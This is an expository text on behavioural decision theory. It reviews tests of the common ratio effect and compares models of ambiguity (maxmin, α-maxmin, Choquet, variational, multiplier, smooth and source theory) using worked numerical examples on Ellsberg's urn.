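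Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that random expected utility is a better way to add randomness to the theory than additive errors. With additive errors, the values a person acts on violate the independence axiom with probability one, because each lottery receives its own unrelated error. Someone using the logit rule will also choose a 49 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 50 per cent chance of it almost half the time, which never happens under random expected utility. Additive errors can also make the more risk-averse of two people take the riskier option more often.

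An important advantage of additive errors is that they fit the extensive evidence from psychology and neuroscience, cited by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, that people make more mistakes when options are closer in value. Scaling down the probabilities brings the options closer in value, which leads to more mistakes under the logit rule but makes no difference to choices under random expected utility. An accurate model may need both additive errors and random variation in preferences.

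### Asking for valuations instead

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the bias from additive error. They distinguish a common ratio effect, which is a pattern in choices, from a common ratio preference, which is a real difference in how someone values the options. To measure the preference, they asked people for two amounts of money:

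- m(AB), the sure amount that is exactly as good as a chance p of $30
- m(CD), the amount that, when won with probability r, is exactly as good as a chance pr of $30

Expected utility implies u(m(AB)) = p·u($30) and r·u(m(CD)) = rp·u($30). Since r cancels, m(AB) and m(CD) should be equal. If m(CD) is larger, the person has a common ratio preference, because she prefers A to B but D to C when the safer prize is between the two amounts.

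More error moves choice probabilities towards fifty-fifty, but it spreads out valuations without shifting their centre if the errors are balanced around zero. An expected-utility maximiser who finds the scaled-down question harder could therefore give more erratic valuations without giving higher ones on average.

The 900 online participants each faced one of three common ratios (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) and five values of p. They also stated how large the riskier prize had to be when the safer prize was fixed. McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference.

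In an appendix to an earlier version of the study, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) report that 5 of the 30 pairs of valuations show a common ratio preference at the 5 per cent significance level, 11 show the reverse and 14 show neither. The table covers the 298 people who faced a common ratio of 0.2. Each cell shows how many people leaned towards the common ratio preference and how many towards the reverse. The rest gave equal answers.

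| p | Stating the safer prize | Stating the riskier prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 standard, 144 reverse | 100 standard, 138 reverse |
| 0.2 | 80 standard, 145 reverse | 94 standard, 151 reverse |
| 0.5 | 123 standard, 115 reverse | 136 standard, 81 reverse |
| 0.8 | 140 standard, 104 reverse | 174 standard, 79 reverse |
| 0.9 | 127 standard, 129 reverse | 143 standard, 91 reverse |

There is no systematic preference overall, but there is one at particular values of p. Both kinds of valuation show a significant common ratio preference at p = 0.8, where the probabilities are close to Kahneman and Tversky's, and the reverse preference at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2.

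The valuations also count against prospect theory as a general account. McGranaghan and colleagues fitted the theory to people's valuations of the unscaled gambles and used it to predict how far m(CD) would exceed m(AB). The predictions ranged from about $3 to $9 across the 15 combinations of p and r. The actual average differences ranged from −$2.05 to $1.00, and 12 of the 15 were negative.

The valuations are an imprecise measure of individual preferences. About a quarter of participants failed at least one of two comprehension questions. The preference a person showed when stating the safer prize also correlated only weakly, at no more than about 0.3, with the one she showed when stating the riskier prize.

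### When valuations mislead

Valuations avoid the bias in choices only under certain assumptions about error. McGranaghan and colleagues used two tests. One compares the average amounts, and the other counts how many people gave a higher amount in each question.

Comparing averages works if errors are added to the stated amount and average zero. If the errors affect utility instead, the comparison can fail. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount of money, and her true answer to both questions is $16, which has a utility of 4. If an error moves her utility up or down by 1, she states $25 or $9, which average $17. If the scaled-down question doubles the error to 2, she states $36 or $4, which average $20. She appears to have a common ratio preference, although she maximises expected utility.

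McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledged this problem. When risk-averse people state the safer prize, additive errors push the results towards a common ratio preference, so such errors cannot explain why most of the average differences in that task went the other way. When people state the riskier prize, the same kind of error pushes the results towards the reverse effect.

Counting the people who give a higher answer to the scaled-down question avoids this difficulty. In the example, if the errors in the two questions are independent, the scaled-down question gets the higher answer exactly half the time. The count requires the two errors to be jointly symmetric, meaning that any pair of errors, measured from a common centre, is as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed.

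Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that weaker assumptions are not enough. They prove that even if each error is symmetric around zero on its own, an expected-utility maximiser could give a higher valuation in the unscaled question with any probability between zero and one. For instance, the error could be spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the unscaled question, and between −0.8 and 0.8 in the scaled-down question. Their construction links the two so that the first error is slightly higher 90 per cent of the time and usually much lower the other 10 per cent. A researcher who counted how often each valuation was higher would then infer a strong reverse preference that does not exist.

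Nobody has shown that people's errors are linked in such a contrived way. The proof shows that the joint symmetry assumption matters, but not that it is false or that it produced the results from the 900 participants. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an empirical reason to doubt the assumption, since earlier research found many discrepancies between valuations and choices. The response task may affect more than people's errors. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that responses to the same common ratio options differ systematically between choosing, pricing and rating happiness. *Ranking versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* similarly suggests that much of the common ratio effect may come from asking people to choose between two options, although other departures from expected utility remain when people rank several.

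### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a different solution, which uses ordinary choices but sets a higher bar. The usual comparison, which they call the weak test, rejects expected utility if the share of people choosing A differs from the share choosing C. Their strong test rejects it only if the majority reverses:

weak test: Pr(A) = Pr(C)

strong test: Pr(A) ≥ ½ if and only if Pr(C) ≥ ½

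Additive errors can pull a person's choice probabilities towards one half but not past it, so they do not bias the strong test. Under random expected utility, both tests are unbiased. The strong test also remains valid when people misperceive probabilities, provided their errors are symmetric around zero.

The strong test detects a common ratio effect in 41 per cent of the 143 designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, and the reverse effect in 7 per cent. In the choices that the 900 participants made after giving their valuations, it detects each effect in 10 per cent of designs.

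Three figures for the same 143 designs appear in this debate: 41, 59 and 78 per cent. Blavatskyy and colleagues' figure of 59 per cent comes from comparing the numbers of standard and reverse violations and, unlike the 41 per cent, doesn't require a majority to reverse. A design in which the share choosing the safer option falls from 77 to 57 per cent can therefore count towards the 59 per cent but not the 41 per cent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also attribute the figure of 78 per cent to Blavatskyy and colleagues, without explaining it. It probably includes every design in which fewer people chose C than A, however small the difference.

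The 41 per cent figure also depends on which side of 50 per cent the shares fall. A design counts if 51 per cent choose A and 49 per cent choose C, but not if 49 per cent choose A and 20 per cent choose C. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid include designs that fall short by no more than sampling error could explain, the figures become 51 per cent for the standard effect and 6 per cent for the reverse.

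They attribute the lower frequency among the 900 participants partly to the choice of problems. They simulated one person who follows prospect theory and calculated her choices for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. She showed the common ratio effect in only 383 of them, or 10.5 per cent. In most of the others, one option was so much better that scaling down the probabilities didn't change her choice. An effect in 10 per cent of designs is therefore compatible with a real and widespread preference. However, she never showed the reverse effect, which was as common as the common ratio effect among the 900 participants.

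### Groups with mixed preferences

The strong test is less reliable when people in a group have different preferences. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility with logit errors. For 60 per cent of people, the scaled gap is 4 in favour of A, and for the rest it is 12 in favour of B. In the first problem, almost everyone follows their preference, so 59 per cent choose A. Dividing the probabilities by four reduces the gaps to 1 and 3. The people who prefer the safer option now make many more mistakes than the others, and only 46 per cent of the group choose C, so the majority choice reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed.

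McGranaghan and colleagues calculated how large an effect such mixtures could produce, assuming only that each person chooses her preferred option at least half the time. Suppose half of a group prefers the safer options, A and C, and the other half prefers the riskier options, B and D. The group could then produce 75 per cent choosing A and 25 per cent choosing C, if the first half chooses at random between C and D and the second half chooses at random between A and B. If everyone makes more errors in the scaled-down problem, the shares could still be two thirds and one third. Most published designs fall within the wider limits, so they don't rule out expected utility combined with unrestricted errors.

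Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such wide limits would hide real violations. They simulated choices by someone who follows prospect theory and prefers $12 for sure to a 50 per cent chance of $30, but a 10 per cent chance of $30 to a 20 per cent chance of $12. With random errors and 100 choices in each problem, the test with wide limits rejected expected utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulated experiments, while the strong test rejected it in 9,727.

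The simulation shows that the wide limits are poor at detecting a real effect. But every simulated choice came from the same preferences, so the simulation does not measure how often the strong test would wrongly reject expected utility in a group of people with different preferences. With only group data, researchers must choose between a test that misses large violations and one that can mistake differences between people for violations.

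### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoid the problem of mixed groups by looking for reversals within each person. Their method uses response times. People tend to choose quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options seem close, so the time a person takes contains information about the strength of their preference on that occasion.

For each pair of options, the method has four steps:

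1. The person makes the same choice many times, with other choices in between, and a computer records each answer and how long it took.
2. For every time limit t, the researchers estimate what share of her choices were for A and took no longer than t. They do the same for B.
3. If the share for A is at least as large as the share for B at every time limit, and larger at some, the data reveal a preference for A. If the opposite holds, they reveal a preference for B.
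4. If neither holds at every time limit, the researchers draw no conclusion.

A formula shows why this works. Let z be how much better A seems than B on a particular occasion. It equals the person's true utility difference plus an error that averages zero, so the average of z is the true difference. She chooses A when z is positive, and she chooses faster when z is further from zero. The condition in step 3 then means that

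Pr(z ≥ k) ≥ Pr(z ≤ −k) for every k > 0.

If positive values of every size are at least as likely as equally large negative ones, the average of z cannot be negative, so A must be at least as good as B. We cannot establish this from choice frequencies alone. Someone who chooses A seven times out of eleven might choose B very quickly the other four times, which would suggest that she sometimes finds B much better but never finds A more than slightly better.

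The method assumes that errors average zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices. It does not require a particular utility function or distribution of errors.

The participants, students at the University of Zurich, each made 198 choices and received payment for one selected at random. A typical common ratio problem offered 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80 per cent chance of 21 francs, and then the same prizes with each probability divided by four. The method revealed a preference in 89 per cent of cases. The table includes only people whose preferences the method revealed in both halves of a problem.

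| Problem | People | Preferred the riskier option to a sure amount | Preferred the riskier option when neither was sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, set I | 94 | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, set II | 95 | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, set III | 97 | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, set IV | 84 | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence, set V | 90 | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence, set VI | 93 | 34% | 53% |

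The reported test statistics imply that 55, 59 and 45 people showed the standard reversal in the three common ratio problems, while 6, 8 and 9 showed the opposite reversal. The common consequence effect was weaker and did not appear in one of its three problems.

Using response times can give a different result from counting choices, as two participants show. In the first common ratio problem, both had a revealed preference for the sure amount, and both chose the riskier option more often once the probabilities were lower. One participant's response times confirmed a preference for the riskier option. The other had chosen it only six times out of eleven and her response times were inconclusive, so she was not counted as showing the effect.

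Small samples limit these results. The mathematical argument applies to a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but the researchers had to estimate both from eleven choices. The logit chooser described earlier picks D only 43 per cent of the time, yet she would pick it more often than C in about 31 per cent of sets of eleven choices. Response times should screen out some of these accidents, but not all. The standard reversals may therefore be somewhat overcounted, although they greatly outnumber the opposite ones in all three common ratio problems.

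The response-time results agree with the valuations more than the two studies' titles suggest. The Zurich problems were similar to Kahneman and Tversky's, and on problems like these the 900 participants' valuations also showed a common ratio preference. So did their choices. Sixty of the participants chose between $24 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $33, and also between a 20 per cent chance of $24 and a 16 per cent chance of $33. The share choosing the safer option was 72 per cent in the first pair and 43 per cent in the second. Twenty-five people showed the standard effect, choosing the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, and eight showed the reverse.

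Random error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the common ratio effect in problems like the classic one. The evidence is much weaker for the wider claim that people have a common ratio preference whatever the probabilities. The valuations reverse when p is low, and the majority reversals in the 2024 data go in both directions equally often.

### What a learner would infer

A preference learner has to choose a model of randomness before it can interpret any of this data. Suppose the person from the start of this section picks A in 77 per cent of repeated choices and C in 57 per cent. A learner that uses the logit rule can fit both figures exactly with expected utility. It infers that she has one stable utility function, does not distort probabilities and makes random errors.

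A learner that assumes random expected utility cannot fit the same figures, because every distribution of utility functions predicts equal shares. To explain the difference, it might add a probability weighting function and conclude that she gives extra weight to certainty. If it then bought insurance for her, it would pay more than the logit learner to remove the last small chance of a loss.

The learners also reach different conclusions if she picks A and C equally often, at 77 per cent each. The learner with random utility functions infers that she follows expected utility with varying tastes. If β is the same in both problems, the logit learner infers a gap in value between C and D four times as large as expected utility allows. It would conclude that she becomes more cautious as the chances of winning fall, which is a reverse common ratio preference.

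Choices with very small probabilities would separate the two models more clearly. If both chances in the first problem are multiplied by 0.01, the logit rule predicts that she will pick the safer option 50.3 per cent of the time, while random expected utility still predicts 77 per cent.

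## How do the main models of ambiguity value an uncertain option?

Probability weighting can explain violations of expected utility when people know the probabilities, but in Ellsberg's urn they know only that 30 of the 90 balls are red and the rest are black or yellow. People usually bet on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No single prior allows both choices, but economists have developed several models since the 1980s that do.

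The bet on black is a convenient way to compare the models. Let winning the prize have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, and let p be the probability of black. Since red has a known probability of 1/3, p can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − p. If someone maximises subjective expected utility and has no reason to think black more or less likely than yellow, they set p = 1/3 and value the bet at 0.333.

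Most of these models use a framework that Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963. In this framework, an act can give a lottery with known probabilities in each state instead of a definite outcome. For example, it might give a 50 per cent chance of the prize if the ball is black. Theorists can then mix two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state, which lets them apply versions of the independence axiom to ambiguity.

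### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, proposed that a person with too little information to form one prior considers a set of them, C. She values an act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s)), over every prior P in C.

The free parameters are the utility function u and the set C. Suppose C contains every prior in which red has probability 1/3 and black has a probability p between 1/6 and 1/2. The bet on black is then worth 1/6 and the bet on red is worth 1/3, so the person bets on red. In the other pair, "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 under every prior in C. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − p, which is lowest at p = 1/2, so it is worth only 1/2. The person therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Maxmin avoids the contradiction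 because the least favourable prior differs between bets, with p = 1/6 for the bet on black and p = 1/2 for the bet on "red or yellow".

Two axioms distinguish maxmin from expected utility. The first, uncertainty aversion, is that any mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. For example, the bets on black and yellow are each worth 1/6. If a fair coin decides which bet a person holds, her chance of winning is half of 2/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. The mixture is therefore unambiguous and worth 1/3, twice as much as either bet.

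Hedging of this kind violates the full independence axiom. The bet on black is as good as the bet on yellow, but mixing each with the bet on yellow improves the bet on black and leaves the bet on yellow unchanged. Maxmin therefore assumes only a weaker condition, certainty independence, which requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with the same constant act. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it cannot hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler also thought people could more easily picture a mixture with a constant act than with an arbitrary one.

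They proved that these two axioms, together with standard ones such as transitivity and continuity, are equivalent to the maxmin formula. The person's choices also determine C uniquely if she is not indifferent between all options and C is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every average of its members).

### α-maxmin

Maxmin can seem too pessimistic, since it ignores how good an act might be under the other priors. An older rule for choosing without probabilities had the same problem. Carbone, Dong and Hey (2017), in *Elicitation of Preferences under Ambiguity*, describe how Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff led to Arrow and Hurwicz's 1972 rule, which averages the worst and best payoffs. α-maxmin does the same for expected utilities:

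V(f) = α·min Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s)) + (1 − α)·max Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s)),

with both the minimum and the maximum taken over C. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is an extra parameter. With α = 0.7 and the same set of priors as before, the bet on black is worth 0.7 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.267. With α = 0.3 it is worth 0.4, more than the bet on red, so the person seeks ambiguity.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci gave the standard axioms for this model in 2004. They kept certainty independence but dropped uncertainty aversion, which would rule out ambiguity seeking. To obtain a fixed α, they also assumed that a person is indifferent between two acts if their expected utilities span the same range across the priors the person considers relevant.

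The theory does not specify which priors belong in C, so researchers must restrict the set to fit the model. Carbone and colleagues set a minimum probability for each of three states and include every prior that meets all three minimums. On a triangular diagram of all possible priors, this set is a smaller triangle.

### Choquet expected utility

Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) took another approach, replacing the prior with a capacity. A capacity v gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, and an event never has a smaller weight than one it contains. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up, so v(black) + v(yellow) can differ from v(black or yellow). If an act gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from best to worst, in events E₁ to Eₙ, its value is

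V(f) = Σᵢ [v(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ) − v(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ₋₁)]·u(xᵢ).

The symbol ∪ means "or". This is the rank-dependent formula with a capacity in place of weighted probabilities. Its parameters are u and the event weights. With three states, six weights are free, because only the impossible event and the certain event have fixed weights.

The key axiom is comonotonic independence, which applies the independence axiom only to acts that never rank two states in opposite ways. The bets on black and yellow rank two states in opposite ways, so mixing them can hedge. Mixing acts that rank no states in opposite ways provides no hedge, so it must not change preferences between them. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state and so never ranks two states in the opposite way to another act. The axiom therefore implies certainty independence.

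A bet on an event is worth that event's weight, so the bet on black is worth v(black). For comparison with the earlier models, each event's weight here is its lowest probability in the set of priors used above. The weights are then 1/3 for red, 1/6 each for black and yellow, 2/3 for "black or yellow", and 1/2 each for "red or black" and "red or yellow". The bet on black is worth 0.167, as it is under maxmin.

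In this example, Choquet expected utility and maxmin give every act the same value, because the capacity is convex. This means that for any events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that when the capacity is convex, the Choquet value equals the lowest expected utility over the core, the set of priors that give every event at least as much probability as its weight. A person with a non-convex capacity can seek ambiguity, for instance by giving black a weight of 0.4. Maxmin does not allow ambiguity seeking.

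Maxmin also allows preferences that no capacity can produce. For example, a person may think the chances of red, black and yellow in another urn are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, or 30, 40 and 30 per cent, or any weighted average of the two. An act worth 1 on red, 0 on black and 2 on yellow has an expected utility of 0.9 under all these priors, so that is also its maxmin value. Her bets would give yellow a weight of 0.2 and "red or yellow" a weight of 0.6, the lowest probabilities she considers possible for each. With those weights, the Choquet value is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8. An observer who saw only bets with a single prize could not tell the two models apart.

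### Variational preferences

In maxmin, a prior is either in the set or ignored. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced this sharp boundary with a penalty c(P), which is larger for less plausible priors:

V(f) = min [Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s)) + c(P)], over every prior P.

Because the person uses the lowest total, an implausible prior matters only if the act's expected utility under it is low enough to offset the penalty. The free parameters are u and the entire penalty function c, which must be convex and equal zero for at least one prior. If the penalty is zero inside a set C and infinite outside it, the formula reduces to maxmin.

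For Ellsberg's urn, suppose the penalty is 2(p − 1/3)², so that an equal split of black and yellow is the most plausible. Priors that contradict the known number of red balls have an infinite penalty. To value the bet on black, we minimise

p + 2(p − 1/3)².

The minimum is at p = 1/12, where the expected utility is 0.083 and the penalty is 0.125, so the bet is worth 0.208. With the same penalty, "red or yellow" is worth 0.542, compared with 0.667 for "black or yellow", so this person also makes both of Ellsberg's choices.

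Doubling the utility of the prize shows how this differs from maxmin. The person now minimises

2p + 2(p − 1/3)².

When the prize's utility doubles, the minimum moves to p = 0, because the drop in expected utility under less plausible priors now outweighs their larger penalties. The value is just the penalty at that prior, 2/9 or 0.222. The bet's value rises slightly, but its value per unit of the prize's utility falls from 0.208 to 0.111. Under maxmin, doubling the prize's utility exactly doubles the value, from 0.167 to 0.333.

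This can reverse a choice. When the prize is worth 1, the person prefers the bet on black to a known 15 per cent chance of the same prize, since 0.208 exceeds 0.15. When the prize is worth 2, she prefers the known chance, now worth 0.30. Certainty independence rules out this reversal, because halving the prize's utility is the same as giving each option only a 50 per cent chance of taking effect, with nothing otherwise.

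Variational preferences therefore satisfy only weak certainty independence. If a person prefers one act to another when she mixes each with the same constant in the same proportion, she must still prefer it if she uses a different constant in that proportion. Her preference may change if the proportion changes. Adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes her ranking, but multiplying every outcome's utility by the same positive number can.

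Because the quadratic penalty for p = 0 is finite, the bet on black is never worth more than 0.222, however valuable the prize. An infinite penalty outside a range such as 1/6 to 1/2 would remove this ceiling.

### Multiplier preferences

The best-known variational preferences outside decision theory are multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent introduced to study economic policies that remain acceptable if the economist's model is wrong. The penalty is

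c(P) = θ·Σₛ P(s)·ln[P(s)/Q(s)],

where Q is the person's best-guess prior. The sum is the relative entropy, a measure of how far P is from Q. A low θ means little confidence in Q. Minimising over all priors gives

V(f) = −θ·ln[Σₛ Q(s)·exp(−u(f(s))/θ)].

The only free parameters are now u, Q and θ. Strzalecki gave axioms for this rule and showed how to measure its parameters from choices.

Whether the multiplier model can explain Ellsberg's urn depends on what counts as a state. The model ranks acts in the same order as the average of −exp(−u/θ) under the single prior Q. If the states are the three colours, and Q gives each a probability of one third, the person obeys subjective expected utility with a more concave utility function and is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.

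We can obtain Ellsberg's choices by treating the possible compositions of the urn as the states. Suppose Q gives equal weight to 15 and 45 black balls. The bet on red has a one-third chance of winning in both states, so it is still worth 0.333. The bet on black has a 1/6 chance of winning in the first state and a 1/2 chance in the second, and with θ = 0.25 it is worth 0.281.

### The smooth model

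The smooth model also starts from several possible priors but assigns each a weight. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value an act by

V(f) = Σ μ(P)·φ(Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s))), summed over the possible priors P.

The weight μ(P) is the person's probability that P is the right prior, and φ is an increasing function. She calculates the act's expected utility under each prior, transforms it with φ and averages the results using the weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is subjective expected utility with an averaged prior. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, the person dislikes variation in expected utility across the priors and is averse to ambiguity. If φ is convex, she seeks ambiguity.

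Suppose φ is the square root function and p = 1/6 and p = 1/2 each have weight one half. The square roots of 1/6 and 1/2 are 0.408 and 0.707, which average 0.558. Squaring this average converts it back into utility and gives a value of 0.311. The discount for ambiguity is much smaller than under maxmin, because the person gives the favourable prior half the weight instead of ignoring it.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the model from three assumptions. First, people follow expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities. Second, they follow subjective expected utility for "second order acts", which are bets on which prior is right. Third, they value an ordinary act the same as a second order act that pays, under each prior, the sure amount they would find as good as the ordinary act if they knew that prior was right.

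Their paper illustrates multiple priors with a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success and who trusts some of them more than others. The couple buying heart-disease insurance were in a similar position with their three websites. If the websites' estimates are the only priors in the set, then under maxmin the couple would act on the highest, 30 per cent, even if they thought that website unreliable. Under the smooth model, they could give that estimate less weight.

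Bets on which prior is right are also the most questionable part of the model. Observers rarely see anyone make them. The model also assumes that people value these bets by subjective expected utility, which is open to Ellsberg's objection too, because a person who knows nothing about the urn's composition may be as reluctant to bet on it as on a colour.

In the smooth model, people's attitudes to ambiguity can also depend on how well off they are. Suppose a person receives a bonus with a utility of 1 whichever ball is drawn. Under maxmin, the bonus and the bet on black are together worth 1.167, so the bet adds 0.167, as it would without the bonus. Under the smooth model with the square root, they are together worth 1.328, so the bet adds 0.328, almost as much as it would for someone with no aversion to ambiguity.

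In *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, Baillon and Placido (2019) explain that adding the same bonus to every utility cannot change the ranking of acts under maxmin, α-maxmin, Choquet expected utility or variational preferences. In the smooth model, the effect of a bonus depends on the function φ. If φ is exponential, a bonus leaves the ranking unchanged, as in the variational model, while if φ is a power function such as the square root, the ranking stays the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number.

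### Source theory

Source theory keeps a single subjective prior but lets people treat equal probabilities differently depending on where they come from. A source is a group of events with the same kind of uncertainty, such as the colour of a ball from an unfamiliar urn or tomorrow's stock prices. For a bet on event E from source S with a prize worth 1,

V = w_S(P(E)),

where P(E) is the person's subjective probability and w_S is a weighting function for that source. Acts with more than two outcomes usually follow the rank-dependent formula, with w_S in place of w and P in place of the known probabilities. Researchers had used this method to fit data for years before Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Source Theory*, gave it axioms. The free parameters are u, plus a prior and a weighting function for each source.

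Source theory's central axiom requires a person's attitude to uncertainty to be uniform within a source. For instance, if she finds betting on A as good as betting on B, she must also find betting against A as good as betting against B. A similar condition applies when she divides the possibilities into three events. The maxmin chooser breaks this rule if we put known and unknown chances in the same source. She finds the bet on black as good as a known 1/6 chance, but values the bet against black at 0.5 and the known 5/6 chance at 0.833. Source theory therefore needs at least two sources to explain Ellsberg's urn.

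Baillon and colleagues illustrate the theory with weighting functions that Abdellaoui and co-authors fitted to one participant, who faced both known probabilities and bets on the French CAC 40 stock index:

known probabilities: w(q) = exp[−1.06·(−ln q)^0.47]

stock index: w_S(q) = exp[−1.14·(−ln q)^0.15]

Suppose someone treats the unknown colours as this person treated the stock index. By symmetry, black has a subjective probability of 1/3, and the bet on it is worth 0.315. A known 1/3 chance is worth slightly more, 0.330. The difference is much larger between "black or yellow", which is worth 0.500, and "red or yellow", the bet against black, which is worth 0.369.

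The same person seeks ambiguity when the event is unlikely. A bet on a stock movement with a subjective probability of 5 per cent is worth 0.261, while a bet with a known 5 per cent chance is worth 0.169. Baillon and colleagues attribute this to insensitivity, the tendency to treat all uncertain events as closer to fifty-fifty than they are. This differs from a general dislike of the source, which would lower the value of bets on both likely and unlikely events.

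The formal theory requires sources with events of every probability in between, so an urn with three colours can only illustrate it.

### How the models are related

The table gives the value of all four of Ellsberg's bets in the examples above.

| Model | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility, p = 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
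| Maxmin, p from 1/6 to 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Choquet, lowest probabilities as weights | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Variational, penalty 2(p − 1/3)² | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.542 | 0.667 |
| Smooth, square root | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| Source theory, stock-index functions | 0.330 | 0.315 | 0.369 | 0.500 |

All the models except subjective expected utility produce both of Ellsberg's choices, so we cannot tell from those choices which of these models is right. The sizes of the discounts are not evidence either, since they depend on the parameters chosen for each example.

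Subjective expected utility is a special case of every model in the table. Maxmin is α-maxmin with α = 1, and also a variational model whose penalty is always either zero or infinite. Choquet expected utility overlaps with maxmin when the capacity is convex, but neither is a special case of the other. Source theory with the rank-dependent formula is a form of Choquet expected utility in which the capacity within each source is a transformed probability.

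Maxmin is also the limit of the smooth model as aversion to ambiguity becomes infinite. An example is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. With equal weight again on p = 1/6 and p = 1/2, the bet on black is worth 0.281 at a = 4 and 0.181 at a = 50, which is close to the maxmin value of 0.167. Multiplier preferences with θ = 0.25 also give 0.281, because they are the same rule as the exponential smooth model with a = 1/θ when the states are the possible compositions of the urn.

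The next table compares what the models allow. "Known probabilities" shows whether the standard version assumes expected utility for them.

| Model | Parameters besides u | Can people seek ambiguity? | Known probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Set of priors | No | Expected utility |
| α-maxmin | Set of priors, α | Yes | Expected utility |
| Choquet | Capacity | Yes | Expected utility |
| Variational | Penalty function | No | Expected utility |
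| Smooth | φ and μ | Yes | Expected utility |
| Source theory | Prior and weighting function for each source | Yes | Weighted probabilities allowed |

### Separating beliefs from attitudes

Suppose one person values the bet on black at 0.167 and another values it at 0.25. The first might think the urn's composition is more uncertain, or the two might agree about the urn but differ in how much they dislike not knowing. Maxmin represents both cases in the same way, with a larger set of priors for the first person. Klibanoff and colleagues object that beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity cannot be separated in this set. If we interpret the set as beliefs alone, everyone who follows maxmin must have the same extreme attitude. Choquet capacities and variational penalties also combine perceived ambiguity with attitudes to it.

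In the smooth model, μ describes the person's information and φ describes her attitude, a distinction that helps predict how she will respond to new information. Suppose the chooser with the square-root φ learns that there are either 24 or 36 black balls and finds both equally likely. If her attitude stays the same, she should now value the bet on black at 0.330. If we know only that another person's maxmin set ran from 1/6 to 1/2, we cannot make a similar prediction unless we assume that the set reflects only information.

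α-maxmin seems to offer the same separation, with the set of priors as perceived ambiguity and α as the attitude. But Dembo and colleagues show that choices may not determine the two separately. In the three-asset experiment that they analysed, which Ahn and co-authors had run, the two states with unknown probabilities are interchangeable, like black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. A person who considers every p from 0 to 2/3, with α = 0.75, values every act exactly as a maxmin chooser does who considers only p from 1/6 to 1/2. The first considers all possible compositions and is somewhat optimistic, while the second rules out the extremes and is as pessimistic as possible. No choice among these acts can distinguish them.

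The same problem affects the example with α = 0.7 and p between 1/6 and 1/2. An observer could describe that person equally well with α = 0.6 and the full range of p, or with maxmin and p between 0.267 and 0.4.

Source theory separates dislike of a source of uncertainty from insensitivity to differences in likelihood within that source. Baillon and colleagues interpret insensitivity partly as perceived ambiguity, since vaguer information makes likelihoods harder to tell apart. However, insensitivity also depends on a person's cognitive ability, so it does not measure beliefs alone.

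### Kinked and smooth indifference curves

The models also make different predictions about how people spread money across uncertain states. Suppose one asset pays out if the ball is black and another pays out if it is yellow. A person who holds equal amounts of both is not exposed to the unknown proportion of black and yellow balls. An indifference curve joins the combinations of the two assets that a person finds equally good.

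In the three-asset experiment, several models lead to the same formula, including maxmin, α-maxmin with a symmetric set of priors, and Choquet expected utility with a convex capacity. If x₁ and x₃ are the payoffs in the two unknown states and x₂ is the payoff in the known one, then

U = ⅔·α·u(min{x₁, x₃}) + ⅓·u(x₂) + ⅔·(1 − α)·u(max{x₁, x₃}).

Here α is interpreted on the assumption that the person considers the full range of p. When α is above ½, the person puts more weight on the smaller of the two unknown payoffs. The weights switch between the assets when the person goes from holding slightly more of one to slightly more of the other, so the indifference curve has a kink where the amounts are equal.

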